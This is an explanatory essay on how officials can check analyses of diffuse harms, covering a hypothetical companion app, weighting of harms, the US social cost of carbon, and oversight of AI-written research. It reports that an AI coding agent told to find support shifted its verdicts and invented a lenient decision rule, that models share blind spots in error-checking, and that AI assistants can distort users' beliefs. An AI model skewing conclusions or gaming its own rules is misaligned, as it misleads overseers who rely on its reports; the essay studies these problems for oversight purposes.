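An analyst can also choose a fair question, estimate the effect correctly, and then distort the conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two AI agents the data that Breznau's 73 teams had used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with neutral instructions, then 20 more times with instructions to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

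| Agent | Instruction | Runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | Estimates that significantly supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% |
| Claude Code | Find support | 18 of 20 | 26.0% |
| Codex | Neutral | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Codex | Find support | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

Claude Code's verdicts went from 10% support to 90%, while its estimates changed no more than chance could explain. Codex's verdicts hardly moved. When Alizadeh and colleagues only told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support, neither the estimates nor the verdicts changed more than chance could explain. The test covered one dataset and two agents, so other agents might behave differently.

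Claude Code changed its verdicts mostly by not committing to a decision rule, such as "the hypothesis is supported if at least four of the six estimates are negative and significant". With neutral instructions, it quoted a rule from its original plan in 10 of its 20 conclusions. When told to find support, it quoted one in only two. Twelve of its plans contained no rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support.

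But writing a rule did not prevent the distortion. At least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have ended in support, because 18 runs did in total. In one of them, Claude Code introduced a rule that counted the estimates pointing in the right direction, whether or not they were significant. A rule helps an overseer only if the producer can't choose or change it to suit the results.

Suppose an agency commits, before anyone has seen the data, to calling the companion app harmful if average loneliness rises by at least 0.03 standard deviations and the margin of error excludes zero. If the company then estimates a rise of 0.05, plus or minus 0.01, and writes "no meaningful harm", an official can catch the contradiction in a minute. The official doesn't have to rerun the analysis, provided the estimate is genuine.

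If the company persuades the agency to set the threshold at 0.10 instead, the same estimate leads to "no meaningful harm". The company could also apply the rule to overall well-being, or only to the first six weeks. In each case, the estimate, the rule and the verdict would be consistent. To object, the official would have to decide which outcome, period and threshold are right, which means redoing that part of the analysis.

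### When a critic names the omission

Officials don't have to think of every omission themselves, because campaigners, rival researchers and competing companies all have reasons to look for what an analysis left out. Once a critic names an omission, the checker has a specific claim to test, as in a debate between AI systems.

This has worked well several times in the dispute about social media. A checker can confirm Twenge's complaint about television from one row of a table. A checker can test the complaint that a meta-analysis mixed one-day experiments with longer ones by sorting 27 studies by length and averaging the results in each group. Reading how the researchers recruited people is enough to confirm that most trials asked individuals, rather than whole schools, to quit. These checks take less skill and time than the original research.

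Finding out whether an omission matters can take far longer than confirming the omission. Felton's point about friends is easy to verify, but measuring their influence would require persuading whole schools to stay off social media, perhaps for years. The checker can confirm in minutes that Haidt and Rausch set aside the benefits, but then has to decide how much those benefits are worth. Even when the new figure is available, people may disagree about its importance. Twenge's objection replaces 0.4% with 0.9%, and a sceptic could call both too small to matter.

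A critic who finds an omission also hasn't shown that nothing else is missing, which is usually harder to check. Capable researchers with strong motives had debated the 2019 study for seven years when Felton wrote that his points about quitting, duration and scale had been largely overlooked. Twenge, Haidt and Rausch had discussed some effects on whole groups, but mainly social exclusion. If an agency publishes an analysis of a companion app and receives no serious objections within 60 days, it has learned much less than it could have from seven years of such debate.

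Critics also tend to look where they have an interest, so the company will look for overstated harms and campaigners for understated ones. Users' grandparents might be lonelier because nobody phones them any more, but they have no reason to read a study about an app they have never heard of.

Two critics working separately can give a rough estimate of how many omissions remain. Suppose each finds ten omissions and five are on both lists. Each critic has found half of the other's omissions, which suggests that each has found about half of all the omissions, so there are about 20 in total. Together they have found 15, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that every omission is equally easy to find and that the critics think independently. If they have similar training, they will probably find and miss the same things,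 and the estimate will be too low. Two copies of one AI model might produce almost identical lists and give the false impression that nearly everything had been found.

Felton makes part of the search more systematic by describing the ideal experiment for answering the question, ignoring cost and practicality, and then comparing it with what researchers actually did. For the companion app, an official might imagine giving the app to some towns and not to others for three years, then measuring the loneliness of everyone who lives there. Writing this down would take an afternoon and require no data. If the official did it before reading the team's study, it would be obvious that the study left out users' families. But the ideal experiment would leave out sleep too if nobody at the agency had thought of it.

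## Can a weighted total of harms be checked?

Even if an agency frames its study of the companion app well and measures every effect it cares about, it has to weigh small benefits to many people against serious harm to a few. The weights it chooses can determine whether it judges the app to be good or bad overall.

### Three questions about one total

Take some new numbers for the app, measured in healthy life-years. One healthy life-year is a year of life in full health, and health economists use units like this to put different effects on one scale. All 10 million users enjoy the app's company, which is worth 0.001 of a healthy life-year to each of them, or about nine hours. Two million of them also become lonelier and lose 0.004 each, or about 35 hours. Finally, 500 users suffer a mental-health crisis. People disagree about how many healthy life-years a crisis should count as, so call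 that number w. The net effect is

10,000,000 × 0.001 − 2,000,000 × 0.004 − 500w = 2,000 − 500w

The app does more good than harm only if a crisis counts as less than 4 healthy life-years.

An official can check the sum in a few seconds with a calculator, and can also check whether the analysts applied the weights they stated. Suppose the analysts state a weight of 5 for a crisis, which gives a net loss of 500 healthy life-years, but their spreadsheet uses 3, which gives a net gain of 500. Anyone who opens the spreadsheet can find the discrepancy.

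Checking whether the weights are right is much harder. The conclusion depends on w, and no amount of data about the app's users could determine w.

The sum also implicitly gives gains and losses equal weight, so an hour gained by a contented user makes up for an hour lost by a lonely one. If losses counted for 25% more than gains, the 8,000 healthy life-years lost to loneliness would cancel the whole benefit, even without counting any crises.

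### Can a weight be right or wrong?

Some philosophers believe there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, w may have a correct value, and an analyst who chooses 1 may be mistaken in the way someone can be mistaken about the distance to the Moon. But nobody has an instrument for measuring w. Other philosophers deny that there is anything to measure. Franco describes noncognitivism, the view that value judgments are neither true nor false, and a version of it in which they express attitudes or emotions. On that version, a checker could find out whose attitude w expresses but not whether w is correct.

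A second approach is to test a weight against **considered judgments**, the moral opinions people still hold after careful thought. If w is 4, one crisis is as bad as 4,000 users missing their nine hours of benefit. An official who finds that absurd has a reason to change w. The official could also look up how the agency weighed a similar crisis caused by a medicine. These tests take little effort and can expose contradictions, but two careful officials could each hold a consistent set of opinions, one with w at 2 and the other with w at 20.

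The agency could instead **ask the public**. Researchers often ask people how many years of life they would give up to avoid a certain illness. A checker can examine who answered and how the researchers worded the question, but the choice of method can greatly change the resulting weights. The Global Burden of Disease project, which compares the damage done by different diseases, used to give blindness a weight of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The older weights came mainly from panels of health professionals. For its 2010 edition, the project surveyed the public, mostly by asking which of two people was healthier, and the weight for blindness fell to about 0.2.

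The agency also has to combine the answers. Suppose three people say that w should be 2, 3 and 10. The app counts as beneficial if the agency uses the median, which is 3, but harmful if it uses the mean, which is 5.

Others think that some harms are **incommensurable**, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Suppose an official cannot decide whether the app's benefits outweigh the crises. If the two were equal, one extra hour of benefit would make the benefits greater. If the official still can't decide after adding that hour, the two were not equal, and no single value of w describes the official's judgment. An honest report would list 10,000 healthy life-years gained, 8,000 lost and 500 crises, without a total. But the agency must decide whether to allow the app. If it allows the app, critics can say it acted as though w were below 4, although the agency could reply that it never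 had such a number in mind.

Some people think that a checker can assess only the procedure for setting the weights. With dated records, a checker can quickly find out whether the agency chose w before it saw the results, consulted people who had been through a crisis, and used the same weight for a rival's app. However, a careful procedure can still produce a weight that most people would reject, and people also disagree about which procedures are fair.

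### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous result about such procedures in 1951. To see the problem, suppose an agency asks three equally large groups of citizens to rank three harms, starting with the worst:

| Group | Worst | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lost sleep | Loneliness | Family conflict |
| B | Loneliness | Family conflict | Lost sleep |
| C | Family conflict | Lost sleep | Loneliness |

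Of three groups, two think lost sleep is worse than loneliness, two think loneliness is worse than family conflict, and two think family conflict is worse than lost sleep. These majority opinions form a cycle, so the agency can't use them to rank the three harms.

Arrow showed that changing the voting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

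- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

An overseer therefore can't demand a ranking procedure that always has all these properties, but can ask which one the agency gave up. For example, the agency could give each harm points according to its place in each citizen's ranking. This always produces an order, possibly with ties, but it breaks the second condition because adding a fourth harm could reverse the order of the first two. A company might then try to influence the result by proposing extra harms.

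The theorem applies to rankings, which contain no information about how much worse one harm is than another. It does not show that all weights are arbitrary or that nobody can add up harms. Healthy life-years do contain this information, and using them assumes that it is comparable between people, so the sum for the companion app falls outside the theorem. The agency still has to justify making those comparisons.

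The theorem also doesn't rule out voting on w. If everyone has a preferred value and likes other values less the further they are from it, the median preferred value cannot lose a majority vote against any alternative. Voting therefore gives the agency a usable number, but it doesn't show that the median voter is right about how bad a crisis is.

### Value judgments inside the numbers

Even if the agency leaves w to politicians, the scientists who supply the other numbers might still have to make value judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't keep values out of their own work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug did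 not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

Counting the crises in the companion-app study could involve a similar judgment. Suppose medical records show 400 clear crises and 200 doubtful ones, and everyone agrees that w is 4. The app produces a net gain of 400 healthy life-years if the scientists count only the clear cases, but a net loss of 400 if they count all 600. A scientist who worries more about missing a crisis than about raising a false alarm will tend to include the doubtful cases.

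One objection is that scientists should report how likely each hypothesis is and let others decide what to accept. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires a judgment about whether the evidence is sufficient. Reporting the uncertainty still helps, because an official who receives separate figures for clear and doubtful crises can calculate the total with and without the doubtful ones and see that the verdict depends on them.

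In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but strengthens it for scientists who advise governments. She concludes that, for practical reasons, these advisers cannot avoid value judgments. For example, an adviser filling in a form that offers only "low", "medium" and "high" risk has to decide which way to round.

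Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists may let the consequences of an error influence how much evidence they require, but should not treat their values as evidence. A doctor could reasonably count a doubtful crisis because missing a real one would be terrible, but should not count it because she dislikes the company. Either reason leads to the same total of 600. If the scientists kept notes on each case and wrote down their rule for doubtful ones, a checker could look through a sample for signs of which reason was used. Otherwise, somebody might have to classify all 600 cases again.

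### The social cost of carbon

The US government has used a weighted total of a diffuse harm, the social cost of carbon, since 2008. It is the net harm, in dollars, from emitting one extra metric ton of carbon dioxide. That ton slightly harms people all over the world for centuries. To estimate the total, analysts project population and income, calculate how much the ton changes the climate, put a price on the resulting damage, and discount future damage to its value today.

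The discount rate determines how much weight future harm gets. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as about $5 today at a rate of 3% a year, and about $14 at 2%.

Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated, Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) lists the values the federal government has used. According to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *New York State Issues Draft Value of Carbon Guidance for Comment*, the estimates that followed a 2017 executive order covered only damage within the United States.

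| Estimate | Value per ton | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 2017 order | $1–7 | 3–7% | United States |
| 2021 interim value | $51 | 3% | World |
| 2023 value | $190 | 2% | World |

The last value comes from the EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). The EPA, the US Environmental Protection Agency, averaged the results of three damage models. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, had already published one of these models and explained why its estimate was higher than an older model's $44. They changed one part at a time:

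1. New climate and economic projections, with a new method of discounting, raised the value from $44 to $59.
2. New damage estimates raised it to $80.
3. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% raised it to $185.

By this calculation, the lower discount rate accounted for 74% of the rise and the new damage estimates for 15%. But the shares depend on the order of the steps. NYSDEC's *Establishing a Value of Carbon* (2021), guidance from New York State's environment department, reports that the older federal models gave $53 at 3% and $125 at 2%. If the rate changes first, it accounts for $72 of the $137 rise from $53 to $190, or just over half. In both calculations, lowering the rate more than doubles the value, which adds more dollars when the damage estimates are already high. A critic could therefore attribute three-quarters of the increase to the discount rate, and a defender only half,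 without either making an arithmetic error.

Choosing a discount rate involves both facts and values. The EPA based its rates on market interest rates, which a checker can look up. But how people today trade money now for money later doesn't establish how much weight they should give to someone born in 2150. The EPA acknowledged that its choice had "normative dimensions".

It also cited a survey that asked economists about the pure rate of time preference, the part of the discount rate that makes a harm count for less just because it happens later. The most common answer was 0, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, an analysis of published estimates, found that raising this rate by one percentage point lowers the social cost by $112 per ton of carbon, or about $31 per ton of carbon dioxide. Using the mean answer instead of the median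 would therefore lower the social cost by about $18 per ton of carbon dioxide.

The choice of whose damage to count makes an even larger difference. Two of the EPA's models put the damage from a ton emitted in 2030 at $230 and $220 worldwide, but at $14 and $16 within the United States. Ignoring damage in other countries would therefore remove more than 90% of the estimated harm. The EPA warned that the American figures were incomplete, partly because they left out most of the ways damage abroad could affect Americans.

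### What happened after January 2025

On January 20, 2025, an executive order from President Trump disbanded the group of federal agencies responsible for the $51 value. In May, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer had a uniform estimate. Clark expected that few if any decisions would require agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions. The guidance limited any consideration of emissions to effects within the United States unless the law required more.

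Clark argued that the estimates were too uncertain, and that comparing them with more concrete costs would mislead the public. The estimates are indeed uncertain. The EPA's 2023 figure ranges from $120 at a discount rate of 2.5% to $340 at 1.5%, according to the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. But an agency that leaves climate damage out of a total gives it a weight of zero, which is hard to defend as a best estimate. Even the much lower estimates in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* include a baseline value of $66. The EPA acknowledged a milder version of this problem in its own 2023 report, where any damage omitted from the models implicitly counted as zero.

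In February 2026, the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and Trump said this would eliminate more than $1.3 trillion in regulatory costs. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that a table in the rule also listed almost $1.5 trillion in new costs, largely from fuel, repairs, insurance and traffic. That total left out damage to the climate and to health. Anyone who found the table could see that the costs exceeded the savings. But the EPA also offered alternative calculations, one of which assumed lower fuel prices and turned the net cost into a saving of $250 billion. Counting only the first two and a half years of fuel purchases, in effect giving later ones a weight of zero, raised the saving to almost $800 billion. The EPA defended the shorter period with studies suggesting that car buyers don't fully value later fuel savings.

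In September, EPA (2026) then announced the repeal of most carbon limits for power plants, claiming it would save more than $300 billion. In October, the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher, 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*).

### Checks that don't require agreement on the weights

An official who doesn't know what w should be can still check whether the verdict depends on it. Suppose the company redesigns the companion app so that the benefits stay the same, the loss from loneliness falls from 8,000 to 7,000 healthy life-years, and the number of crises falls from 500 to 400. The new version is better however much loneliness and crises count, as long as both count as bad. This **dominance test** takes only two subtractions here.

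A different redesign might reduce the benefits from 10,000 to 9,000 healthy life-years, leave the loss from loneliness at 8,000 and cut the crises to 200. The net effect is then 1,000 − 200w, which is better than the original's 2,000 − 500w whenever w is above about 3.3. If everyone agrees that w is between 4 and 20, they can agree that the redesign is better than the original. But if w is above 5, the redesign still does more harm than good, and having no app would be better than either version. A dominance test would miss this unless having no app were one of the options compared.

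The official can also calculate the value of w at which the total changes sign, which is 4 for the original app. If estimates from surveys, doctors and earlier decisions all fall between 10 and 30, the app does net harm throughout that range, so nobody has to choose an exact number.

Officials can apply the same test to climate rules. Suppose a rule costs $100 for each ton of carbon dioxide it avoids. It passes at all three of the EPA's discount rates, which give values of $120, $190 and $340 a ton, but fails at the 2021 value of $51. A rule that cost $30 a ton would pass at all four values, and one that cost $400 would fail at all of them. Much of the dispute about discounting would therefore not change the result for the cheapest and most expensive rules.

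Sometimes the sign of the total doesn't depend on the value given to carbon. Roy and Palmer's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards* (2025) estimates that repealing the power plant limits would cost American society a net $128.9 billion through 2050, counting only the effects on health and on the power sector's finances. Any positive value for carbon would make the repeal look worse. Someone who rejected the $190 figure could still accept this conclusion, but would have to trust the health estimates and the money value put on illness and death. American Action Forum's *Trump to Repeal All GHG Regulations on Power Plants* reports that the EPA's own analysis of a proposed repeal left out greenhouse gases and still found that costs exceeded benefits under one of its cost estimates.

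These tests need a count of the harms, even if nobody has agreed on their weights. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* quotes the EPA's 2026 analysis of its repeal of stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants. The analysis listed heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer among the known effects of breathing fine particles, but the agency "did not quantify or monetize" the rule's effects on them. Without an estimate of the number of heart attacks, a reader can't calculate how much weight each one would need to change the verdict.

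Even with a full count, the tests may not show whether the companion app does more good than harm. If reasonable values of w run from 1 to 10, it could do either. The threshold may also be uncertain, because it depends on a small difference between two large totals. If each user gained 0.0009 of a healthy life-year instead of 0.001, the total would change sign at w = 2. If each gained 0.0008, the benefits would only cancel the loneliness, and the app would do net harm if crises counted at all. Few surveys could measure a nine-hour benefit that precisely, so the official may have to improve the estimates before testing the weights.

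The check is even harder when several weights are disputed. If the official varies the weight on loneliness as well as w, there is no longer a single threshold, and more combinations of weights can reverse the verdict. Somebody also has to decide which values are reasonable. The company might insist on including w = 1, while campaigners might reject anything below 20, and deciding between them requires the kind of value judgment that the test was supposed to avoid.

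The official can still find out who set the weights, when they did so and what they stood to gain. If the company used w = 10 to criticise a competitor and w = 3 to defend its own app, it needs to explain why. For the social cost of carbon, much of this history is in public documents. The EPA's 2023 estimates followed recommendations from the National Academies, and EPA (2024) quotes peer reviewers who called them a "huge advance". An elected president decided to abandon them. A checker can confirm both facts in an afternoon, but people will still disagree about whether experts or elected politicians should set the weights. Most people who will live with the damage in 2150 have not been born, so they can't take part in either procedure.

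## What can an overseer check when an AI system wrote the analysis?

AI systems can already write research faster than officials can read it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or more than 70 a week. An official who spent a working day on each could check five a week, so overseers will often want to check only part of what they receive.

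### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose an AI system delivers a 400-statement report on the companion app, and an official checks 40 statements picked at random. If 40 of the 400 are wrong, the official has about a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

Now suppose that only one statement is wrong, but the verdict depends on it. The report might say that the analysis included people who deleted the app before the second survey, when the analysis dropped them. If the official checks 40 of the 400 statements at random, the chance of picking that one is 10%. To have a 95% chance, the official would have to check 380.

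If all 40 statements are correct, the official can be fairly confident that no more than about 27 of the 400 are wrong, because with 28 errors the spot check would have found at least one 95% of the time. But the check could still have missed an important error.

These figures assume that the official recognises every error in the sample. If the official overlooks half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls from 99% to about 88% when 40 statements are wrong, and from 10% to 5% when one is. A spot check is therefore likely to catch an AI system that invents citations throughout a report, but will probably miss a single bad decision about whom to leave out.

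### Finding the statements that matter

The official would do better to start with the statements the verdict depends on most. If there were 12 of these and the official knew which they were, checking all 12 would certainly include the wrong one and leave time to check 28 others at random.

Somebody first has to identify the 12. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) proposes that researchers who work with AI keep a map of their project. Arrows connect the project's questions, claims, sources, assumptions and tests, so that if an assumption fails, anyone can see which claims fail with it. AI agents could draft the map, but experts would have to check it and fix any missing or mislabelled connections. The paper also warns that the length of an AI system's answer is a poor guide to how long it takes to check, because a brief answer can introduce an assumption that takes days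 to investigate.

For example, the report might mention in passing that the comparison group consists of people of the same age who never installed the app. An economist would see that the whole causal estimate depends on this choice, because the group is used to estimate what would have happened to the app's users without it. A newcomer could take it for a routine detail. To recognize that the estimate depends on it, the official needs much of the knowledge that the analysis itself required.

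A computer can use trial and error to find some of the statements that a verdict depends on. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, recommend changing one assumption, constant or piece of data at a time and rerunning the analysis. If the result stays the same when it ought to change, the analysis never used that item. An agency could do this for every statement that corresponds to something in the code. However, a verdict may stay the same when either of two statements is removed but change when both are. Testing one statement at a time would miss this, and 400 statements make 79,800 pairs to test.

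### What the report claims and what the code tests

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things in any check that uses software. The claim is what the author states in words. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as a statistical script. The verdict is what the software returns, such as "p < 0.05", which is much narrower than the conclusion that a product is harmful. Even when reliable software ensures that the verdict follows from the script, the script may not test the claim.

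Suppose an AI system's report claims that an app made its users lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, but the analysis script leaves out everyone who skipped the second survey. An overseer who reruns the script will get 0.05, even though nobody has tested the claim for all users.

The same problem arises when an AI system translates a theorem into Lean. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether such a translation is faithful. They conclude that the person responsible for a claim sometimes has to decide what it means.

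They give an example in which an author claims that the largest value of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.368, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. Their software proved the claim under the first reading and refuted it under the second, but only the author could say which was intended. The phrase "the app's users" is similarly ambiguous because it could mean everyone who installed the app or only those who still use it a year later.

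Some of these mismatches are easy to find. Eigner and colleagues recommend translating each script into a literal sentence, such as "compares the average scores of people who answered both surveys", and comparing that sentence with the claim. An official could make this comparison in minutes, with much less work than writing the script. But if an AI system writes the sentence, it may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the script. Eigner and colleagues have not yet measured how often their method catches mismatches.

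### What an overseer can require

An agency can refuse to consider an AI-written analysis unless the company supplies certain materials.

The most basic things to check are the **data and code**. With these, the agency can have an AI agent reproduce the results cheaply, and can compare the scripts with the claims. Code alone may not be enough. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out research, mostly in computing. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but for only 38% had they released the random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) or execution traces (records of the steps the system took) needed to reproduce a particular run.

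A **plan fixed in advance** lets the agency check whether the analysis followed rules that were not chosen to suit the results. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found that an AI agent told to find support for a hypothesis can change its verdict even when its estimates barely change. A date on the plan proves little if the company kept the plan to itself, because an AI system could try 1,000 analyses and then write a plan that matches the most favorable one. The agency should therefore receive the plan before the AI system receives the data.

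Eigner and colleagues built a statistical tool that requires an AI agent to write all the code for two separate environments, one in Python and one in R, before it runs anything. Published default rules settle whatever the analysis plan leaves open, such as whether to use a two-sided test. If the results from the two environments agree, the calculation is probably right, but the plan may still be bad.

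**Logs of every analysis** show how many attempts preceded the published one. Suppose the companion app has no effect, and a campaign group's AI system runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level. The chance that at least one will be statistically significant is 64%. An overseer who sees only that test might take it as evidence of an effect, but one who has the log can see that it was one of 20 and discount it.

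Reading such a log takes little time, but the log can miss analyses. For example, a company could first explore a copy of the data on another computer. The agency can prevent this if it controls the data and allows access only through a machine that records everything. The agency can't easily do this when the company collected the data itself.

Of these requirements, only an **independent rebuild by a different model** tests the framing. The agency could give a second model the raw data, but not the first report, and ask it whether the app is bad for people. Any disagreement between the two models would need explaining, but the agency can't tell how much agreement means unless it knows how often different models make the same mistakes.

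The agency could also require a person to approve each stage, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the work. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with an AI literature-review tool that needed the user's approval to continue past certain points. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in AI-written summaries that nobody had checked further. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more. The study measured reported trust, not how carefully people checked.

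An agency that doesn't want to write its own rules could start from *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), a consensus list intended to make research that uses these models more transparent and reproducible.

### How well people and AI systems find errors

A checker who has all the materials still has to notice what is wrong. Researchers test this by planting errors in papers and counting how many a reviewer finds.

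Human reviewers have often missed major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into medical articles and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found about three on average. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none.

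Early AI systems were not clearly better than human reviewers at finding errors. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* cites a test in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 planted errors, about as many as human reviewers did. In *FLAWS* (2025), a test with 713 planted errors, no model found more than 39.1% of them, even when it could suggest ten possible errors each time.

Three studies from 2026 report higher scores, but their tests differed too much for the scores to measure progress precisely. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers with planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used papers in astrophysics and machine learning.

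| Study | Papers | Errors found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subject areas | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81.1% |

GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's test, reviewed papers for about 30 cents each. It caught 71 planted errors in ten papers, but it made 512 comments in total. Some of the other comments may have identified genuine flaws in the original papers, and others may have been mistaken, so an official would have to sort through about 50 comments per paper. Zubeldia and colleagues did measure false alarms and found rates below 10% for most systems.

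The share of errors found depended heavily on the type of error. In the astrophysics papers, an AI coding agent found 91% of the numerical errors, partly by writing and running its own checks. No system found more than 47% of the errors in how papers described the work they cited, and the system that did best was the only one that always retrieved the cited papers. Given the same instructions, three leading models also differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

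A checker of social research also has to judge whether a study's design can support its conclusion. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. In each pair, one proposal came from a published paper and the other was a copy with typically about 2% of the text changed to introduce a flaw. About a fifth of these flaws were confounded comparisons, in which the groups differed in something besides the factor under study.

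The best models chose the sounder proposal in about 78–79% of pairs, where a pair counted as correct only if the model chose correctly with the proposals in both orders. Guessing would give 25%. The score probably understates the models' ability, because Ebadian and colleagues removed many of the easier pairs and estimated that about 14% of the remaining pairs were not valid.

The models sometimes chose a flawed design because it seemed more specific, transparent or conventional. One model chose a proposal that openly disclosed a leak of information over one that left its procedure unspecified. These mistakes are still a warning to overseers, because a company could exploit them by describing a weak study in great detail.

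All these tests used errors that researchers or AI systems had invented. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a system that catches 71% of planted errors could catch a much larger or smaller share of real ones.

### Errors that different models share

Using several models helps, but less than their separate scores suggest. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same review system with six different models, which individually found between 33% and 71.6% of the errors. Together they found 83.3%, missing about one in six. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the six together would have missed fewer than one error in 100, and the best two alone would have missed only 9%. The six models missed more than that because some errors were hard for all of them.

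Litvak combined the results of every system in the psychology test, which raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. In one case, the deleted text included a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statement.

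Seven is a small number, but it suggests that if the companion-app report never mentions users' families, a second model may not mention them either.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model reaches the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and each verdict is either "harmful" or "not harmful". If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong when they agree is only about 1%. If the second model is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, that chance rises to nearly 6%, which is still lower than the 10% for one model alone. Agreement is even weaker evidence that the code tests the claim, because two models can misread an ambiguous claim in the same way.

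### Overstated causal claims

One common flaw, claiming cause and effect from a cross-sectional study, is much easier to find. Such a study measures each person once, which is generally not enough to show causation. A checker only has to compare the study's design with the wording of its conclusion.

Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used large language models to make this comparison in 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles. They found causal language in 46% of the articles, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*. The annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024, according to the study's abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). *Narrative License*, a page by the researchers'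 lab, attributes most exaggeration of this general kind to the desire for a clear story and to academic incentives, rather than to deliberate deception.

The wording of an abstract affects whether readers take it as evidence of cause and effect. In an experiment with 1,105 people, many did so when the abstract used causal phrasing. They did so less often when it named the study's method or described only an association.

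AI can also introduce overstatements. Isch and colleagues had five language models each summarise 100 articles. The summaries sometimes dropped the articles' caveats or presented associations as causal. Asking the models to be cautious reduced these errors, and some prompts produced summaries with fewer overstatements than the original abstracts.

An agency can have an AI system screen every submission for unsupported causal wording at very little cost. But an official who reads only an AI-written summary may see "the app makes people lonelier" when the study found only that users were lonelier. Screening also can't determine whether the app makes people lonelier, since a claim can be true even if the study doesn't support it.

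### "Who's in Charge?" as a worked case

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is a large study of a diffuse harm, and AI systems did most of the measuring. It looked for conversations in which an AI assistant could disempower its users, meaning lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

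The study used 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. The analysis had two main steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each type of potential disempowerment. It also rated related factors, such as how vulnerable the user seemed.

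The most common severe problem was reality distortion, such as Claude confirming a user's belief in an elaborate plot against them. The models flagged severe potential for it in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that relied on users' ratings could therefore miss the problem or make it worse.

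The public paper lets an outsider check some of each part of the analysis:

| Part | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The definitions and rating instructions, which are public | Whether single conversations are the right thing to study, since the harm may build up over months |
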